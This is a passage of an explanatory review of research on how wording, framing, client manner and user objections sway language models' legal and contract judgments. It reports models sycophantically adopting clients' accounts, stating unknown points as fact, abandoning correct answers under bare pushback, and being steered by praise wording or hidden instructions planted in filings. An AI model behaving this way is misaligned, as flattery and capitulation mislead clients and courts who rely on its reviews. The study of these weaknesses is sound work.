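GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, included 84% of the facts in its memos but stated only 58% consistently with the court's findings. It addressed 54% of the legal points that the experts considered necessary. Zhang and colleagues treat a large gap between the first two figures as a sign of sycophancy, since the model has recorded the client's story without correcting it.

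One employee, for example, wanted unpaid performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it got only 10% of the facts and none of the legal points right by the court's standard. It had accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the performance pay, or whether a figure on the payslip was a commitment to pay.

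Some of these failures have causes other than sycophancy. A model without reliable information about when a bonus is legally due would make the same mistake even if it had no tendency to please clients, and even an independent lawyer can't always predict what a court will find. Zhang and colleagues partly answered this objection by making sure that the truth could be worked out from the client's undisputed facts. A better test would have the employer consult the same model about the same dispute. If both sides got the answer that they should win, ignorance of the law would be a poor explanation.

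The client's manner also mattered, even though the underlying facts stayed the same. Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. Clients who challenged the lawyer lowered performance much less. In a dispute about a photograph published online, a reluctant client gave evasive answers about whether the picture was masked and where the report had come from. Kimi K2.6 wrote that the photograph was identifiable and the report fabricated, instead of recording these points as unknown, which made the client's case look much stronger than the client's answers supported.

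## Can a contract's wording change how a model rates its terms?

The drafter of a contract is also an advocate. A seller who expects a customer's lawyers, and perhaps a language model, to review a contract can choose words that make its terms sound fair. A good reviewer ignores wording that doesn't change anyone's rights. But changing one word can also move a large loss from one party to the other, and a reviewer who has learned to ignore wording may miss that change.

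### One liability cap in four versions

Suppose a factory buys a packaging machine for $200,000 in ten equal monthly instalments. The contract includes a liability cap, which limits how much the buyer can recover if the seller breaks the contract. The machine fails after the buyer has paid two instalments. The table shows four ways to write the cap.

| Version | Wording | Most the buyer can recover |
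|---|---|---|
| Plain | The seller's total liability is limited to the total price payable under this contract. | $200,000 |
| Praise | Reflecting a standard and balanced allocation of risk, the seller's total liability is limited to the total price payable under this contract. | $200,000 |
| Recital | The parties negotiated this clause, each with independent legal advice. The seller's total liability is limited to the total price payable under this contract. | $200,000 |
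| One word changed | The seller's total liability is limited to the total price paid under this contract. | $40,000 |

The praise has no legal effect. It doesn't change who pays or how much, and a court deciding whether the cap was balanced would look at the cap, not the adjective. "Standard" does make a factual claim, that other sellers use such caps, but it is very weak evidence because a seller would want to write it whether or not it was true.

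The recital leaves the amount unchanged but may affect whether a court enforces the cap. In nearly every US state, section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a court refuse to enforce an unconscionable term in a sale of goods. According to *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (Kancelaria Skarbiec, 2026), by the Polish lawyer Robert Nogacki, courts consider both how the parties made the contract, including any surprise or oppression, and the terms themselves. The more unfair the process was, the less unfair the terms need to be for a court to refuse enforcement, and vice versa. A buyer who bargained over the cap with a lawyer's help will find it hard to claim surprise. But the recital could be false, so a reviewer should check it with the buyer.

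The plain version and the recital version are therefore a matched pair for some questions but not others. Both should get the same answer when a model is asked how much the buyer can recover under the cap. But if the question is how likely a court is to enforce the cap, the recital may justify a higher estimate. An experimenter who counted that increase as a framing effect would be treating sound legal reasoning as an error.

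The most a buyer can recover here is $160,000 lower with "paid" than with "payable", assuming that a court counts only the instalments paid before the failure, though the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. A buyer who lost $150,000 would recover all of it under "payable" but only $40,000 under "paid".

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested models on Chinese criminal cases with both legally irrelevant and legally material edits. They found that existing models often reacted to irrelevant edits and confused related statutes. One of their measures counts only how often an answer changes after a material edit. A reviewer who read "paid" and lowered the maximum from $200,000 to $100,000 would pass on that measure whether or not $100,000 was correct. A test therefore also has to check that the new answer is right, as some of their other measures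 do.

### Changes that a reviewer should notice

No experiment seems to have tested "paid" against "payable", but *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) made similar edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. The 373 altered sentences kept 93% of the original words on average. Most of the edits reversed or changed a legal rule, for example by replacing "must" with "may", "before" with "after", or "the insurer" with "the insured". A DeepSeek model then rated from 1 to 10 how well each altered sentence preserved the legal meaning of the original.

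The model gave identical sentences 10.00 on average and unrelated sentences 1.06. The altered sentences averaged 6.69, which most users would take to mean a fairly faithful version of the law. Sentences with "must" changed to "may" scored 4.72, while those with "may" changed to "must" scored 8.02. Baral concludes that the model rated how serious an edit was, not whether the law had stayed the same. But the second edit is also serious for the person affected, because it turns a choice into a duty.

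This leniency is partly due to the marking instructions, which set a deduction of one point for each legal error. A reversed duty counts as a single error. When Baral replaced the list of error types with a bare instruction, the edits lowered the sentences' scores by 69% of the gap between the scores for an identical sentence and an unrelated one, compared with 42% under the detailed instructions. Baral did not test harmless paraphrases, so it is unclear whether the model would have rated them higher than the edits that changed the law.

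A reviewer given a whole contract must also find the change. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws such as ambiguities, omissions, inconsistent terms and broken cross-references in more than 7,500 contracts. Some flaws contradicted another part of the same contract, and others contradicted the law. In one American case that the paper cites, a construction contract omitted a waiver of consequential damages, and the contractor became liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

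GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B had to say whether each document contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash found more than 90% of the flawed contracts in most categories, which sounds impressive until one looks at the false alarms. Let p be the share of documents with a planted flaw, r the share of those that the model flagged (recall), and q the share of its flags that were right (precision). The share of unaltered documents that it flagged is then

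false alarms = p r (1 − q) / [q (1 − p)].

The table applies this to ambiguities that conflict with another part of the contract. The published accuracy figures imply that p was about 49% for commercial contracts and 29% for non-disclosure agreements.

| Model | Commercial contracts: flawed ones flagged | Commercial contracts: unaltered ones flagged | Non-disclosure agreements: flawed ones flagged | Non-disclosure agreements: unaltered ones flagged |
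|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 82% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 74% | 90% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% | 97% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 88% | 24% | 70% |

On commercial contracts, these models' warnings were almost worthless. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly everything, and three of the four models flagged unaltered contracts more often than ones with planted flaws. Some of the false alarms may have been right, since real contracts contain mistakes, but that doesn't explain why adding a flaw would make a warning less likely. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash separated the two groups by a wide margin, and only on non-disclosure agreements. It had an advantage because it had written the flaws.

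Some of the planted flaws might also not be flaws in a lawyer's judgment. Three researchers in language processing checked a quarter of them and accepted 98.6% of those, but the project's legal expert confirmed only that the categories were realistic.

Models do much better when they only have to find a clause. In *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly reported that a contract had no relevant clause in 1% to 7% of cases, and one version of Qwen3 8B did so in 31%. Gemma 3 4B never made this mistake, but its overall score was among the lowest, probably because it returned some text for almost every question. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A company can probably trust a strong model to find the liability cap, but these results don't show that the model would notice if "payable" had been changed to "paid".

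### The same clause under a different question

The customer's lawyers choose the question, and its wording can affect the model's verdict more than anything in the clause. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about some 7,600 legal texts, phrasing the question for each text in five ways. The seven English tasks included spotting liability caps, non-compete clauses and hearsay. The German task was to identify void clauses in consumer contracts, and the Polish task was to identify abusive ones.

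For a liability cap, the neutral phrasing asked what the clause specified about liability and offered the answers "Cap" and "Uncapped". The other phrasings asked whether the clause specified a cap, or whether the model agreed, didn't agree or disagreed that it did. The table shows how often each model put an English text in the category the question named, such as clauses with a cap. In the last column, a "no" counts as putting the text in that category. The table omits the "don't you agree" version because it is ambiguous.

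| Model | Neutral choice | "Does the clause…?" (yes) | "Do you agree that…?" (yes) | "Do you disagree that…?" (no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

A consistent model would have the same figure in every column. Braun ran each prompt once at a temperature of 1.0, so individual answers are noisy, but noise would not push the totals this far in one direction.

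Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. His figures clearly show that models said "no" more often when a plain yes/no question replaced a neutral choice. The evidence from the "disagree" question is weaker. There, "no" means that the clause has a cap, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of neutral answers saying it has no cap. All five models said "no" less often than they gave the neutral answer with the same meaning.

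The agreement score used earlier for opposite questions gives a similar result, with most of Braun's models leaning towards "yes". Across "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", four models answered "yes" 10 to 15 points more often than a consistent model would, and GPT-4o did so 1 point less often.

The lean also varied with the task. Llama 3.1 8B said yes to 52% of liability-cap questions when asked whether it agreed and to only 26% when asked whether it disagreed, which fits Braun's reading. When the question was whether a sentence contains a definition, the two rates were 96% and 60%. This resembles the finding in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* that a negation can reverse a model's lean. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) also found a yes-no bias, on moral questions. Unlike Huang, Braun used phrasings that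 can't separate the answer word from its position and the verdict, so the lean may not come from the word "no".

Whatever the cause, a reviewer can get very different accuracy from the same model by rewording the question. Under the neutral question, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Cap" for all but 5 of 1,246 clauses, although only half had a cap, so its accuracy was 50%. The model was 80% accurate when asked whether the clause specified a cap, 86% when asked whether it agreed that the clause did, and 41% when asked whether it disagreed.

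GPT-4o, a much larger model, changed its assessments too. It called 31% of the Polish clauses abusive when asked whether each clause was abusive, and 57% when asked whether it agreed that the clause was abusive. In German, it called 17% of clauses void when it had to choose between "void" and "valid", and 37% when asked "Is the clause void?" A consumer organization that screened thousands of contracts would report very different numbers of illegal clauses depending on which question it used.

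### Ordinary meaning, checklists and objections

Some scholars and US federal judges have asked language models what a disputed phrase ordinarily means. For example, an insurer and a customer might disagree about whether a policy that covers "vehicles" covers an electric scooter. In *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), models' answers to such questions were unstable and sensitive to subtle changes in the prompt. Even the models that best matched native speakers' answers predicted those answers only weakly.

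*Prompting from the bench* (2025), which appears to be a fuller account of the same study, describes 138 items based on real insurance contracts. Every model was inconsistent across variants of a question, and some gave nearly the same answer whatever the scenario, much as Llama 3.1 8B did with "Cap". The models tested included GPT-4, and stronger models may do better.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It asks what term the parties would have written when a contract doesn't address a point. Lawyers largely agree that this is the goal in such cases, so the experimenters could identify a correct answer. They report that interpreters can recover the parties' intentions from the rest of the document. When questions about a dispute were asked from each party's side in turn, the answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the other disputes, roughly one in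 seven, the answer changed with the side asking, though some of those changes may be noise.

Newer models change their answers less, but they still respond to things that have nothing to do with the contract. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a non-disclosure agreement supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 statements, for example that the recipient may copy confidential information. They kept the contract and the statement the same, but the prompt showed the statement either alone or with the other 16.

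Showing the whole list changed 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 90 answers, 5 of Claude Sonnet 5's and 15 of Qwen 3.5 9B's. Most of these changes didn't show up in accuracy because corrections and new mistakes cancelled out. Qwen's 15 changes, for instance, produced a net gain of one correct answer. When the prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer the chosen statement last in the list instead of first, 14 of its 90 answers changed, 12 from correct to wrong and 2 from wrong to correct.

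Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model's answers change when the prompt stays the same, a baseline that most studies of contracts omit. Given the same prompt twelve times, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on 29 of 30 statements. With twelve prompts that varied what else the model saw and had to answer, it did so on 23. The drop of 20 percentage points has a 95% interval of 7 to 37 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 30 to 27 and GPT-5.6 Terra from 24 to 22. Sonnet's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5% to 85.3%. A law firm that adds a question to its checklist may therefore change the model's answers to the existing questions, even if the overall quality of the review stays the same.

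A model may also change its answer when a user disputes it. In *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, Devadiga and Lakshman (2026) challenged models' answers to 180 legal questions, including some about contract clauses, with forceful objections that gave no legal reason. Across 6,305 exchanges, models abandoned initially correct answers in 62.1% of cases. On questions with four options, 49.6% of answers switched to the wrong option that the user had suggested. Models switching at random would have chosen that option at most a third of the time, so the suggestion itself had an effect.

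The abstract doesn't give separate results for contract clauses or say how often the same pressure corrected a wrong answer. Initial accuracy was between 60% and 69%, so many answers needed correcting. But an objection without a legal reason gives the model no information about which ones, and a lawyer who objects to every unwelcome answer will end up with reviews that mostly repeat the lawyer's own opinion.

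### Whether to keep a promise

Reviewers also advise clients on what to do under a contract they have already signed. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked five models about efficient breach. For example, a seller might break a contract with one buyer to accept a better offer from another, and still come out ahead after paying damages that fully compensate the first buyer. Some legal theorists see a contract as an option to perform or pay damages, while others think breaking it is wrong even if the damages cover the loss.

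Every model received the same scenarios, and the study collected 158,388 decisions. In the baseline condition, Claude Opus 4.1 advised breach 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 advised it 100% of the time. In his own summary of the study, Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, reports a rate of 71.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. He adds that every model correctly calculated the point at which breach becomes profitable, about $2,001. The models therefore probably disagreed about whether profit is a good enough reason to break a promise.

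Adding a liquidated-damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for a breach, made models advise breach 8.9 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 19.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 advised breach every time in the baseline, so its rate could not increase.

A liquidated-damages clause is a term of the contract, so a model's response to one is not a framing effect. The clause removes uncertainty about the cost of a breach and shows that the parties had considered the possibility, so a careful adviser might well give more weight to paying. To isolate the wording, an experimenter could keep the sum and the conditions the same, but write "if the seller breaks its promise, it shall pay $2,000" in one contract and "if the seller withdraws, it shall pay $2,000" in another. A model that recommended breach more often with the gentler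 "withdraws" would be responding to tone.

Telling the model to act as the client's attorney had no consistent effect. It raised advice to breach by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and left GPT-5 unchanged. The choice of model mattered more than either the clause or the role. Two companies with the same contract and facts could receive opposite advice because they use different models. Rizner recommends checking important advice with several models and suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI name a model in the contract.

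### Praise that everyone can see

None of these experiments tests the praise in the liability cap. Nogacki argues that such language can bias a model's review of a contract, and he calls its deliberate use "contractual steganography". This language is visible to everyone and contains no command to the model, unlike hidden instructions such as the tiny white text for which a Connecticut court sanctioned a litigant in August 2026.

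Nogacki argues that an experienced lawyer skims phrases such as "in accordance with generally accepted practice" because every drafter thinks their own terms reasonable, whereas a model processes the phrase along with everything else and may treat it as evidence that the clause is fair. He expects the effect to be largest for borderline clauses, such as a cap that is slightly too low, while a grossly unfair clause would still look unfair. He bases this partly on an earlier experiment in which fake references swayed judges most when two answers were close in quality.

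He acknowledges that nobody has tested in a controlled experiment whether a visible sentence telling the reader how to regard a clause works in a contract. No such experiment seems to have appeared since. He also acknowledges that the studies he relies on tested the mechanism, not his clauses.

The legal study closest to his claim is by Malhotra and Dawar, who added legally irrelevant cues to 100 decisions of the Supreme Court of India. Nogacki reports that a cue of authority changed 37% of verdicts for Grok 4.3 and 33% for Llama 4, and that favourable framing changed every verdict in the most extreme case. GPT-5.4's sensitivity to framing rose from 71% to 76% with more reasoning, but a difference of that size on 100 cases could easily be chance. For all of these figures, Nogacki gives no baseline for how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. The study also concerns who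 should win a lawsuit, where the facts may leave more room for doubt than a numerical cap in a contract does. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang and colleagues report that reframed descriptions changed 28.6% of decisions on average, but some of those rewrites altered the substance.

Nogacki's example of a decorative citation is a liability cap that cites section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. That section is about good faith in performing a contract, not liability caps. He argues that models check whether a source exists but not whether it supports the claim. He cites a study by Apurv Verma in which 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to non-existent cases, but only 37% to 83% of citations to the right case with the wrong page number. A wrong page number is a different error from an irrelevant source, though, and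 a model that knows what section 205 says could notice the mismatch without looking up a page.

Experiments outside the law give conflicting predictions. A comment declaring a program correct, much like a clause declaring itself balanced, made GPT-4o accept more Python programs. But the 2026 judge models that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked good answers down for padding and invented references. A recent model might therefore rate the praised cap lower than the plain one, in which case adding the praise would harm the seller. The lower rating would still be an error, since the cap is the same, but it would give drafters no reason to add the praise.

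The experiment would be fairly cheap to run. It needs a set of caps that lawyers consider borderline, each in three versions: plain, with praise, and with a neutral sentence of the same length to separate the effect of praise from that of extra text. The "paid" version would show whether the clause's terms affected the model's rating at all, and repeated runs would supply the baseline. Nogacki suggests that lawyers compare a model's assessments of the full contract and a stripped version.

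He also advises lawyers to ask about a particular clause rather than the whole contract. "Is this cap fair?" calls for a general impression, which the word "balanced" might influence. The answer to "What is the most the buyer can recover if the machine fails after two instalments?" is a dollar amount that the buyer can check against the clause and the payment schedule.

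## Are models swayed more than people?

People, like models, are easy to sway. For example, fake references influenced both human judges and models in the study whose method later researchers followed. Some experiments have found models steadier than professional judges. Nogacki, however, expects an experienced lawyer to skim past a drafter's praise that influences a model.

To find out whether models are swayed more than people, researchers have to give both the same items. Several studies do this, but others test only models and compare them with human results from earlier experiments on different material.

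### Hardship stories and fixed rules

Chun and Elkins tested whether emotional stories change decisions that follow written rules (*The Paradox of Robustness*, 2026). They wrote nine scenarios about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. In one, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the lender should refuse. One version of the prompt adds the applicant's vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds a neutral passage of about the same length, and a third raises the score to 700, which should reverse the decision.

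Eight models made each decision 20 times: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3 32B, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3 models. Favourable decisions were 0.1 percentage points less common with the emotional story than with the neutral passage (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). Of 6,734 matched pairs, 88 flipped in the applicant's favour and 106 against, a flip rate of 2.9% and a net shift of −0.3%. Chun and Elkins do not report how often decisions flipped when the same prompt was repeated, but such an even split looks like noise. By contrast, when a decisive fact changed, the models gave the new correct decision 82% of the time, and at least 97% of the time in the loan and triage cases.

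Chun and Elkins report the effect as Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions and gives more weight to gaps near 0% or 100%:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The models' h was 0.003, while Chun and Elkins put human framing effects at 0.3 to 0.8. The 72% and 22% in the disease problem give an h of about 1.05.

They conclude that the effect on models is roughly 100 times smaller than the effect on people, but they tested no people. Their closest human comparison is a review of 48 studies of jurors who were told to disregard inadmissible evidence and partly failed to (h of 0.30 to 0.45). But an illegally obtained confession can be a real reason to think a defendant guilty, while a hardship story is no reason to think that 672 is more than 680. Loan officers might also get nearly all of these cases right.

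The models might have ignored the stories only because the prompt instructed them to. Chun and Elkins therefore removed the instruction and labelled the story "APPLICANT STATEMENT". The story then raised favourable decisions by 1.0 point (−2.5 to +4.6). The prompt still included rules that hardship stories don't count, so in a harder test Chun and Elkins deleted those too and placed the story among the facts of the case. The shift was 2.4 points (−1.1 to +5.8). Neither result is statistically significant, but the second interval extends to almost twice the 3-point shift that Chun and Elkins treat as negligible. A modest effect therefore remains possible when the prompt contains no instruction or rule to disregard the story.

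Stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to be more persuasive shifted decisions by only 0.6 points. The paper gives a flip rate of 43% for these stories, compared with 2.9%, but the 43% may come from pairing answers to different cases. About a third of decisions were favourable, so pairing decisions at random would give a flip rate of about 44% (2 × 1/3 × 2/3).

A one-line instruction to approve regardless raised the models' approval rate from 34% to 85%, far more than any story did. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was essentially unaffected.

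### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared a model with real judges on the same case. It repeated an experiment in which the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges, and later 91 students, to decide an appeal by a senior officer convicted of aiding war crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law requires the officer's help to have been specifically directed at the crimes.

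In half the materials, the defendant deeply regretted the violence and had helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. In the other half, the defendant showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The experimenters also varied whether the precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table, calculated from the published regression, shows how each change affected the share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

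| Who decided | Precedent favours reversal | Defendant is unsympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | +15 points | +35 points |
| 91 students | −32 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o, 100 runs | −22 points | −6 points |

GPT-4o and the students followed precedent, and sympathy made little difference to them. The judges responded to sympathy, and precedent shifted their decisions in the wrong direction, though not by a statistically significant amount. When the defendant was sympathetic but precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it all 25 times, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

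Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each version. The sympathetic defendant was also a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so nationality may explain part of the judges' response. In a second experiment, about a car accident, sympathy did not influence the 61 judges. Posner and Saran report that models mostly ignored it there too.

GPT-4o showed no sympathy effect when it was told that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. It showed one only when it took the role of a legal scholar assessing the trial court's ruling. Posner and Saran say this made GPT-4o more like the judges, but by their description it agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

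Results varied more among newer models. Sympathy did not affect Gemini 3 Pro's decisions, while Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4.1 also favoured the sympathetic defendant, but only at one of two temperature settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one of two. These models read all the documents in full, whereas GPT-4o had to read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that summarizing removed the subtle cues about the defendant, but they also report that those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full.

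### Is it better to ignore sympathy?

Legal formalists think judges should apply the law and nothing else, and by that standard GPT-4o did better than the judges. Legal realists reply that judges often depart from a rule for moral or practical reasons, and that this can prevent absurd results. Posner and Saran lean towards the realists. They argue that the model decided like the students, and that few people think students would make better judges than professionals. They conclude that the model is probably the worse judge.

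That argument assumes students are worse at the skill the experiment tested. Students have no experience running trials or assessing witnesses, but they could still be better at ignoring a defendant's character when answering a question about the definition of a crime.

Posner and Saran also discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee. An algorithm predicted that risk so much better than judges did that using it could have cut jailing by 42% without increasing crime. A formalist can take this as evidence that judges do harm when they consider other things, but a realist can answer that few areas of law depend on a single risk that a formula can predict.

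Even a realist would find the judges' behaviour in the war-crimes case hard to defend. The precedent was not binding, so they were free to reject it, but that doesn't justify doing so more readily for a likeable defendant. Remorse might be relevant as evidence that the officer never meant to assist the crimes, but no judge gave that reason. None of them mentioned sympathy, so the losing side would have had no chance to answer it.

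In other cases, ignoring an emotional story could be a serious fault. In a further test by Chun and Elkins, accounts of torture and persecution had no effect on decisions about late asylum claims. Chun and Elkins had tried to choose rules with no exceptions that such a story could support. But if a rule has an exception for people in extreme circumstances, the story may be the evidence that the exception applies, and a model that gives it no weight because it is emotional would get the law wrong.

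### Moral dilemmas

The clearest evidence that models are *less* steady than people comes from questions with no rule to apply. The yes-no bias mentioned earlier appears in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which gave the same dilemmas to people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first experiment used 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, with 285 people from a representative US sample. Two more experiments, with 474 and 491 people, used reworded dilemmas and everyday ones from a Reddit forum.

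The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. Most models also leaned towards "no", while people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. If a model answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", it has recommended both staying and leaving.

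Only the lean towards "no" is a framing effect. A preference for inaction can be a consistent moral position, and many people share it, so a model that shows it more strongly than people do is not necessarily making an error.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final experiment on where the biases come from. Both biases appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 with chatbot training, but not in a version without that training or in one trained on data from psychology experiments. The amplified biases are therefore not present in every language model.

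These comparisons can also depend on small details of format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements are untenable. This casts some doubt on estimates of how much more models prefer inaction than people do. It matters less for the finding that models contradict themselves, since that is itself a sensitivity to format.

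### The order of the evidence

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each had one part that suggested guilt and another that suggested innocence. In an earlier experiment, 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, had rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the same cases in English translation, 720 times each.

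People and models all gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. The table shows the average increase in points. Some raters gave only a final rating, while others also gave one after reading the first part.

| Who rated | Final rating only | Rating halfway as well |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The order of the evidence affected GPT-4o about as much as it affected people, and GPT-5.2 much less. Giving a rating halfway through the evidence made the order matter more for all three. It also made GPT-4o harsher overall, raising its final ratings by 0.7 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.3 when the incriminating part did. People's final ratings instead moved further towards whichever part they had read last.

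### Victims and prestige

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT 5, aiming for ten answers to each scenario. The human figures come from earlier studies. Liu changed the details of those studies' scenarios to keep the models from recognizing them, so people and models did not judge the same items.

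| What changed | Effect | Models | People in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Rise in the student's moral rating, on a 9-point scale | 0.5 to 1.9 | 0.5 |
| The employer sued for discrimination is prestigious | Compensation, relative to an ordinary employer | 1.6 to 3.1 times | 3 times |
| The person who stole from patients is a doctor, not a receptionist | Change in sentence | −3 to +13 months | +8 months |
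| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Rise in the likelihood of a death sentence, on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.5 |

Having an iPad broken doesn't make its owner more trustworthy, but both people and models judged as if it did, and the models' bias was at least as strong. Prestige mostly affected the models less than it affected people. Some of its effects may be fair, since employees of a prestigious firm may lose higher wages, and a doctor who steals from patients may betray more trust than a receptionist does.

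The small differences, of 0.1 to 0.6, could easily be chance, because ratings for the death sentence varied from 3 to 9 between runs and there were about ten answers per version. Liu also reports that models, unlike people, did not judge an assault victim less favorably when she had first agreed to intimacy with her attacker. But only the two ChatGPT versions rated both this victim and one who had never agreed, and they gave both women 9 out of 9, so a small penalty could go unnoticed.

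### Rules, emotional appeals and close cases

| Study | Same items for people and models? | Clear rule? | What changed | Who was swayed more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chun and Elkins | No, human figures borrowed | Yes | Emotional story | People, by the borrowed figures |
| Posner and Saran | Yes, but GPT-4o read some summaries | Partly, a non-binding precedent | Defendant's character | Judges, but not students |
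| Cheung and colleagues | Yes | No | Wording of the question | Models |
| Bessis and colleagues | Yes, in translation | No | Order of the evidence | GPT-4o about as much as people, GPT-5.2 less |
| Liu | No, human figures borrowed | No | Victimhood or prestige | Models by victimhood, people mostly by prestige |

Models look steadiest when a rule settles the answer. Two researchers found that hardship stories had almost no effect on models' verdicts about loans, where there was a rule to apply. The same researchers found that models' support for robbing a store, a dilemma without such a rule, changed considerably between "should" and "should not" questions. But the rule may not explain the difference, because the experimenters changed a story in the loan cases and the question in the robbery case. Testing this would require adding emotional stories to dilemmas without a rule, and asking about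 the loan in opposite ways ("Should the bank approve?" and "Should the bank refuse?").

The kind of material added probably matters too. An emotional story without relevant facts gives a model no evidence about a credit score, whereas an expert's statement that some work is faulty is evidence if true. Expert statements of this kind reversed many correct verdicts in the test by Brown and colleagues, but nobody gave them to people, so the result can't show that models defer to experts more than people do.

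Models can be hard to sway even in a close case. Chun and Elkins tested a loan applicant with a credit score of exactly 680 and other figures just inside the limits, and the models approved the loan every time, with or without the story. In another case, a student who had finished 40% of an assignment had to show "substantial progress", and the story raised approvals by 8.2 points (−1.5 to +17.9), with shifts of 50 points for Llama 3 8B and 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast. This is weak evidence, because each model made only about 20 decisions per version. A third case, about a patient with intermittent confusion, showed no such shift. Still, a vague term like "substantial" leaves more room for a story to matter than a number does.

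The comparison also depends on which people take part. The two law graduates who compared legal arguments for Suttle and Lillis agreed with each other barely more often than chance. In the war-crimes appeal, sympathy influenced the judges but not the students, so if Posner and Saran had tested only students, they would have found no sign that people are easier to sway than GPT-4o.

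## Why does wording move verdicts?

A change of wording can move a judge's average score by a tenth of a point and still flip a fifth of its verdicts. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how. Suppose a judge accepts a text when

q + b > t,

where q is the quality the judge perceives, t is its pass mark and b is the credit that a favourable wording adds. The wording then changes the verdict only on texts that would otherwise miss the pass mark by less than b. If quality follows a normal distribution centred on the pass mark, with standard deviation σ, the flip rate is

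F = Φ(b/σ) − 1/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With b = 0.1 and σ = 1, about 4% of verdicts flip. If the texts are closer in quality, with σ = 0.2, the same b flips about 19%. The average score rises by 0.1 in both cases.

If σ = 1 and the average text is two standard deviations above the pass mark, only about 0.5% of verdicts flip, so almost any judge will look steady on a test made of easy cases. This fits the earlier results, in which fake references mattered most between answers of similar quality, and models leaned toward yes or no mainly on dilemmas where they were close to undecided.

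### Training that rewards agreement

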